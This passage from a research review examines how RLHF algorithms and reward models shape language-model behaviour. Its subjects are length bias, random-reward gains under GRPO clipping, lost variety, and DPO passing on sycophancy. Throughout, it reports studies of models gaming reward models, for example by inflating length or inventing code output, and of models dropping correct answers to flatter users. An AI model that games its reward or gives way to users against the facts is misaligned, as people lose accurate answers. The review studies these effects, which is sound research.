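Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models together on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The main model was meant to learn what people wanted, and a smaller "bias-only" model to learn length. To keep the smaller model from learning much about meaning, they gave it a higher learning rate and added random noise to its input. They fitted the models' combined output to people's choices, then discarded the bias-only model and ran PPO with the main one. They also ran PPO separately with the bias-only model and with an ordinary reward model.

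The starting policy's responses averaged 513 in length, probably measured in characters because the team capped responses at 512 tokens. PPO raised the average to 689 with the ordinary reward, 684 with the bias-only reward and 586 with the corrected one. The correction removed more than half of the growth, and the bias-only reward reproduced nearly all of it.

The bias-only model probably captured more than length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that the preferred response was the longer one in 58% of test pairs from the same Anthropic data. Shen and colleagues report in one comparison that the bias-only model agreed with people's choices about 67% of the time, so it must have learned something else as well. In a comparison of model sizes, the smallest version agreed only 56.4% of the time, which length alone could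 explain, and Shen and colleagues say they used that size in the PPO experiments.

The scores of the trained policies raise the same doubt. On a second set of prompts, the policies trained with the bias-only and ordinary rewards wrote responses of almost equal length, but four of five reward models scored the bias-only policy higher. Either the bias-only model had learned some other feature that those reward models score highly, or PPO had introduced one. Singhal and colleagues' formula is a cleaner test because it depends only on length.

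Shen and colleagues also found that the KL penalty had a large effect on length. On a summarization task, the policy's summaries averaged 51 tokens with the penalty and 220 without it. GPT-4 chose the shorter summaries 58% of the time.

### Length-corrected rewards since 2025

Newer corrections reduce length bias but don't remove it. Li, Cheng and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.533 between length and the scores of an ordinary reward model. Their method, which penalizes activations that reveal an unwanted feature, lowered the correlation to 0.468, the best result among the methods they compared.

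Zhao and colleagues found that scores rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, so subtracting a fixed amount per token would penalize long responses too heavily. They trained a small network to predict the score from length alone, then retrained the reward model so that its scores no longer correlated with the prediction. They tested the corrected reward model with best-of-8 and DPO, avoiding PPO because it takes more compute and is sensitive to settings. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correction shortened the average response from 148 to 125 tokens under best-of-8 and from 254 to 174 under DPO. Even with the corrected reward, DPO produced longer responses than best-of-8 did with the original. The two methods may have applied different amounts of optimization, and DPO learned from existing response pairs rather than from the policy's own samples.

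Corrections can also look more successful than they are. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) retested a published method that estimates the effect of length and subtracts it from the score. Across all responses to a set of chat prompts, the method cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n and reinforcement learning compare responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newest reward models ended up favouring shorter responses. For three of them, this bias was stronger than the original one. On maths problems, all five reward models tested favoured longer responses after the correction. Fein and colleagues had already found signs of overcorrection in recent reward models that developers had trained to have no length bias.

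Response length can grow by very different amounts under the same reward model. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model whose developers had curated its data to limit length bias. Responses on a chat benchmark doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with the same reward model and algorithm, and its responses grew only from 192 to 204 tokens. Lamparth's group used different prompts and capped training responses at 256 tokens, which left much less room for growth. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the way GRPO averages its loss over tokens also affects length, an influence that comes from the training algorithm rather than the reward.

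Li, Lou and colleagues prevented the doubling by dividing each reward by

1 + α × (length / average length in the group)

With α = 0.33, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. A bad response with a reward near zero gains almost nothing by being short. Subtracting a penalty from the reward, however, favours short responses even when they are bad, and the subtractive penalties tested lowered the task reward at every strength. This may help explain why the length penalty of Singhal and colleagues failed on two datasets. When the reward was divided instead, Qwen3-8B's responses averaged 1,178 tokens, and its benchmark score was 92.8, compared with 90.6 under ordinary GRPO.

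Lamparth and colleagues found another side effect of subtracting a length penalty. Their strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady, and the policy expressed slightly more confidence in its answers. They ran each setup with four random seeds and concluded that the penalty had redirected optimization from length to confidence. As with the signal added in the GPT-4o update, the penalty may instead have diluted the rest of the reward. Replacing the length term with random numbers with the same spread would help distinguish the two explanations.

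*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov et al., 2026) describes how T-Tech trained a 32-billion-parameter model for its internal applications. Because GRPO had exploited the reward model's bias toward long answers, T-Tech multiplied the reward by a length penalty and strengthened the KL penalty. It then compared, under the same algorithm, a general reward model with one also trained on the company's own preference data. On internal requests, responses averaged 286 tokens with the general reward model and 362 with the adapted one, which also scored lower for quality. On a public benchmark, both averaged 1,261 tokens, so a test on public prompts alone would have missed the difference.

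## Behaviour produced by the training algorithm itself

A reward that carries no information about a behaviour cannot select for it. If the behaviour still changes in the same direction across repeated training runs, the cause must be the training procedure or the initial policy. The clearest examples come from training models on maths problems with random rewards.

### Training on random rewards

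*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) used the GRPO algorithm to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized for maths. Normally, a program gives a response 1 point if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The paper compared this reward with several worse ones, including a random reward that gave each response 1 or 0 with equal probability. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems.

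| What earned a point | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 points |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Part of the gain from random rewards came with more frequent use of Python code. The share of the model's responses containing code was 65.0% before training and as high as 95.6% after training on random rewards. The model could not run this code, so it made up the output. Best-of-n with the same random rewards would have left the share at 65.0%.

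The untrained model was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. If those rates had stayed the same, writing code more often would have raised accuracy by about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. Making the untrained model start every response by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15.0 points. Writing code more often therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the improvement.

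The same training produced little improvement in Llama and OLMo models and made some worse. One OLMo model already wrote code in 98.0% of its responses, but only 21.0% of its responses with code were correct, compared with 40.0% of those without. Strengthening a habit improves accuracy only if the habit makes correct answers more likely. In the same way, a policy that tended to agree with users might become more sycophantic even if the reward did not depend on agreement.

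### How clipping could favour likely responses

Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on how far an update can move a token's probability. With random rewards, a token's advantage is as likely to be positive as negative, so without clipping the increases and decreases in its probability cancel on average. Clipping can upset that balance because GRPO usually makes several updates with each batch of responses, eight in these experiments. Once earlier updates have moved a token's probability past the limit, clipping blocks updates that would move it further but not updates that would move it back.

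Suppose that ε is 0.2 and advantages are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Two tokens had probabilities of 0.85 and 0.02 when the policy wrote the response:

| Old probability | Current probability | Ratio ρ | Effect of advantage +1 | Effect of advantage −1 | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.12 | Up | Down | None |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.71 | Up | None | Up |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.50 | None | Down | Down |
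| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 | Up | None | Up |

In the third row, a positive advantage gives min(1.5, 1.2) = 1.2, which doesn't change if the probability rises further, so training doesn't push it up. A negative advantage gives min(−1.5, −1.2) = −1.5, which still depends on the probability, so training pushes it down.

Clipping therefore pulls the rare token's probability back whenever it moves too far in either direction. The likely token has no effective upper limit, because its clipping limit is 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02 and no probability can exceed 1. Random increases in its probability can last, while clipping counteracts large decreases. Over many batches, this could concentrate the policy on outputs it was already likely to produce.

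Shao and colleagues tested this idea by removing clipping in three ways. They deleted it from the training code, or changed either of two batch sizes so that each batch was used for only one update and no token could reach the limit. Code use and accuracy rose with clipping, but there was no reliable improvement without it.

This optimizer ablation has two weaknesses. The runs with altered batch sizes made eight times fewer updates, so their models had less opportunity to change for any reason. The runs without clipping varied greatly with the random seed, and some reached high accuracy. The paper's first version, from June 2025, presented the mechanism as a conjecture, while the revised abstract of February 2026 states more firmly that clipping can amplify existing habits.

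Random rewards could also strengthen a habit by chance, without systematically favouring it. Suppose updates randomly raise or lower the share of responses that use code until it gets stuck near 0% or 100%, where almost all the responses in a group are alike. If these changes average out to zero, a share that starts at 65% will end near 100% in about 65% of runs and near 0% in the rest. Shao and colleagues saw large gains with all four non-zero reward probabilities they tried, from 0.001 to 0.7. Under this model, the share would end near 100% in all four runs about 18% of the time, so a few successful runs can't rule out chance.

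Lambert, one of the co-authors, warns in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that a developer whose reward is faulty may end up pushing the policy toward whatever bias the training code has, such as a bias toward length.

### Whether the model remembered the answers

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2.0% correctly.

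They then trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorized. Accuracy improved steadily when the reward reflected how close the answer was to the correct one. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced no reliable gain.

They also found that the untrained model did much better on MATH-500 without the official chat template, the fixed text that normally surrounds a user's message. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the performance the model already had without the template. A sycophancy experiment could have the same problem. If an unfamiliar prompt format hides a base policy's tendency to agree with users, training may seem to create that tendency when it has only taught the policy to respond properly in that format.

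The evidence of memorization is strong, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't show that memorization caused the whole gain. Long sums with decimal answers differ from MATH-500 in many ways, and writing imaginary code may not help with them. Wu and colleagues also rely on clipping in their explanation. They argue that a model assigns high probability to the tokens of a memorized answer and that clipping then favours those tokens, so clipping would be how training amplifies memorized answers.

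### Doubts about clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same main settings but different training software. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Over several runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, contrary to what Shao and colleagues had found.

Chen and colleagues also calculated that the ordinary part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This is weaker evidence than their experiment because, with random rewards, the ordinary part points in a random direction at each update and largely cancels out, while a bias that always points the same way adds up. A bias 17 times smaller than the ordinary part would overtake its accumulated effect after about 300 independent updates.

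Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. They measure the damage as the total push that correct responses should receive minus the push those responses actually receive. When n of the 16 responses to a problem are correct, the average damage is n(16 − n)/16, which is 4 when n is 8 and 1.75 when n is 14. It is also 1.75 when n is 2, so the formula alone does not show that strong models are damaged less. The average damage also equals the whole push that an accurate reward would have given, which means random rewards give correct responses no net push on average. This may explain why a strong model's accuracy fluctuates less, but not why it rises.

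Chen and colleagues found gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A version of Llama trained on another model's reasoning improved both with and without clipping. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down around step 150. This model may also have seen the test problems, since the team reports signs of contamination in both models it came from. But a smaller Qwen-Math model with possible contamination did not make similar gains, so contamination alone is evidently not enough to produce them.

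### Separating the responses from the learner

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic word problems to avoid contamination. They trained versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its development. At the end of general pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Rewards for correct answers raised this by 79.5 percentage points on average, and random rewards by 4.3. A slightly later version, which had begun training on a mixture with more maths and other task-focused data, started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points from random rewards.

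The later version might have gained more because it wrote better responses, or because it learned more from any given response. To separate these explanations, the team had each version write a set of responses, assigned random rewards, and trained both versions on both sets. They ran each combination 16 times:

| Responses from | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
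|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets of responses, so response quality cannot fully explain the difference. Its advantage was 3.9 points with the earlier version's responses and 10.8 with its own, which suggests that the version and the responses reinforced each other. An experimenter could use the same crossed design to trace sycophancy, by training with every combination of two rewards and two optimizers. Changing only one factor at a time would miss a case where an optimizer causes sycophancy with one reward but not the other.

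The best results in the table need more caution than the averages, because picking the best of 16 runs by test accuracy is a form of best-of-n selection with the correct answers as the reward. One run reached 80.0%, but its group gained only 4.5 points on average. The effect also varied across the model's development. Among 12 versions from the later stage, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three.

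The prompts mattered too. Mao and colleagues took a version that started at 20.5% accuracy and trained it on prompts in which random tokens replaced the question. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems reached as high as 68.5% in some runs, but when random tokens replaced the instruction as well, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The reward contained no information in either case, so the instruction must have drawn out behaviour that training could strengthen. In preference training, prompts full of users' opinions might similarly draw out agreement.

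*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, treats the cause of these gains as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Memorization cannot explain gains on newly generated problems, and clipping cannot be necessary if accuracy also rises without it. The starting model clearly matters, but it is uncertain whether training systematically pushes the model toward its existing habits or changes those habits at random and the successful runs attract attention. A study of sycophancy with random rewards should therefore report the average of many runs.

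### Loss of variety

Reinforcement learning often makes a policy's responses less varied. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared supervised fine-tuning, best-of-n and PPO on summarization and instruction following. PPO generalized better than supervised fine-tuning to unfamiliar inputs, especially those least like the training data, but its responses were much less varied.

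This loss can occur without any flaw in PPO, because the ideal optimum and best-of-n also concentrate on high-scoring responses. If raters prefer one style, a policy that learns their preferences perfectly will use that style more often.

Entropy is high when a policy spreads its probability over many responses and low when it almost always writes the same thing. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Clipping can therefore reduce variety even when the reward does not favour particular responses. This is firmer evidence of an effect of the algorithm than the disputed gains in accuracy, but it comes from maths responses and does not show how much of the loss of variety in a typical chatbot is due to clipping.

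Less variety could also make sycophancy more consistent without making it more common on average. A policy that agrees with a false claim half the time on every prompt might come to agree always on half the prompts and never on the other half. The average rate would stay at 50%, but some users would get the wrong answer every time they asked. An experimenter who recorded only one response per prompt would not notice the change.

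### Dividing by response length

GRPO can also change response length because it averages the training loss over the tokens in each response. This divides the penalty for a wrong answer by its length, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains how that can make wrong answers longer.

Suppose two wrong answers to a problem have 100 and 400 tokens, and both have an advantage of −1. Each token of the short answer gets a weight of −0.01, and each token of the long one gets −0.0025. Training therefore suppresses each token of the short answer four times as strongly, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Correct answers tend to get shorter, because training reinforces the short ones more strongly. The reward is the same for both lengths, so best-of-n would not favour either.

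The net effect depends on how often the policy is right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* describes responses getting longer when accuracy is low and shorter when it is high, and calls the effect minor in GRPO. The effect is stronger in GSPO, a related algorithm that clips whole responses instead of individual tokens. GSPO clips more of the training signal, so correct responses dominate, and its responses tend to get shorter.

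Measured changes under GRPO are fairly small. In *R²PO* (2026), which tests a variant of the algorithm on 100 school maths problems, wrong answers grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while correct answers stayed at 212. Some of this growth may occur because, as a policy learns to solve the easier problems, its remaining mistakes are on harder ones, which usually need longer answers. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a related training method produced longer responses when it learned from both correct and incorrect answers than when it learned from correct ones alone, which is further evidence that wrong answers are involved in the growth.

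The proposed correction, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length and the division of rewards by their standard deviation. Its developers found that it kept wrong answers shorter without reducing accuracy. Wang, Basu and colleagues later compared the two algorithms on a model with 0.5 billion parameters in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026). Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 34.23% with Dr. GRPO and 34.24% with GRPO.

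*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that many open-source versions of PPO make the same division by length, although PPO's original formula does not. Researchers who attribute longer responses to a reward model should therefore check their training code for it. The division could also affect sycophancy. If a reward model gives a short and a long flattering response the same low score, training will suppress the long one less, so flattery may become less common but more elaborate.

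### When equal preferences get unequal weight

Algorithms also differ in how they use the spread of scores. Razin and colleagues showed that a reward model that gives similar scores to all of a policy's responses trains that policy slowly, even if it ranks them correctly.

Best-of-n gives the same result whether gushing comments on a poem outscore measured ones by 1 point or by 0.01. In the basic form of policy-gradient training, however, the push toward gushing is p(1 − p) times the gap in score, where p is the current share of gushing comments. For the earlier policy, which writes a gushing comment 30% of the time, the push is 0.21 for the larger gap and 0.0021 for the smaller one.

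GRPO removes this difference by dividing by the standard deviation, so in a large group the push is 0.46 for either gap. An experimenter who switched from a simpler algorithm to GRPO might then see a sudden rise in flattery. The preference for gushing would come from the reward model, but the algorithm would determine whether it had much effect on the trained model's behaviour.

The same division gives extra weight to rare successes. When rewards are either right or wrong, the advantage of a correct response is

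√(number of wrong responses / number of correct responses)

In a group of 16 responses, a correct response gets an advantage of 3.87 if it is the only one, but an advantage of 1 if eight are correct. Wang, Basu and colleagues point out that a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question therefore gets the same large weight as rare good reasoning. They replaced the formula with one that gives every correct response the same weight. The small model's accuracy then averaged 43.1% on four benchmarks with a limited set of possible answers, compared with 38.5% under GRPO. On four benchmarks with open answers, the averages were about the same, at 30.1% and 30.0%.

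These results fit the idea that GRPO rewards guessing, but they measure accuracy, not how often the model guessed. The extra weight might also strengthen a rare kind of flattery. If one response in a group of 16 contains it and only that response satisfies a faulty judge, GRPO will push toward it nearly four times as strongly as it would if half the group had done the same.

### Sycophancy from pairs that contain none

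These experiments measured reasoning, length or variety, not sycophancy. They show what training algorithms can do, but not that the algorithms made any chatbot sycophantic. The most direct evidence on sycophancy comes from DPO, which has no separate reward model.

DPO uses the formula for the ideal optimum in reverse. If a policy is the best one for some reward, then the reward can be recovered from the policy, apart from a constant that cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt:

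implied reward = c × log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here c is the KL penalty coefficient. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Suppose c is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The implied rewards then differ by 0.14 points. Under the formula, this gives raters only a 53% chance of choosing the preferred response, so training continues to widen the gap.

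Because the policy also acts as the reward model, an experimenter cannot hold the reward fixed while changing the optimizer, but can still change the responses, the preference labels or the training formula. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) changed all three.

One study asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model answered correctly, then challenged each answer with one of 11 replies, such as telling the model to acknowledge its mistake. OLMo 3 7B gave up its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards, but the training data contained no clear examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 conversations. In those 11, both the preferred and the rejected response did what the user asked.

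In about half of the pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give way when challenged. Training on these pairs alone produced a policy that gave way 35% of the time. When the team reversed the labels to prefer the smaller model's responses, the rate fell to 0.6%, well below its level before training.

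The reversal is strong evidence that whether DPO produces sycophancy depends on its data, because only the labels changed while the algorithm, prompts and responses stayed the same. DPO apparently taught the policy to behave more like one Qwen model and less like the other, and this carried over to challenges that the data did not contain. Although each pair looks neutral, the full set contains information about the two models that wrote the responses.

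To check whether training passed on sycophancy in particular, Blank and colleagues trained 15 policies on responses from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving way accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained policies' rates. However, larger and more capable models also tended to give way more often, so some of the correlation may reflect a general difference in ability. For instance, a policy that learns to follow instructions more closely may be more likely to obey when told to acknowledge a mistake.

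Another experiment used Tülu 3, whose original DPO stage had slightly reduced this kind of sycophancy. The team kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen models. After DPO on these pairs, the policy gave way more than twice as often. The choice of responses determined whether sycophancy rose or fell. The earlier comparison with imitation suggests that the training formula affects how much of it the policy learns. A developer who searched the data for flattering examples would find none to remove, and discarding up to 60,000 pairs that an automated method had linked to the behaviour made little difference.

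Evidence about reinforcement learning itself is less consistent. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions more after its final training stage. The training algorithm could have caused this, because verifiable rewards should do little to favour or discourage agreement with a user's opinions. But Blank and colleagues found that the 7B model's tendency to abandon correct answers stayed about the same through that stage. The two results are compatible, because a model can become more likely to agree with opinions without abandoning correct answers more often. Both studies compare released versions of the model from before and after the stage, so they can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of its rewards and prompts.
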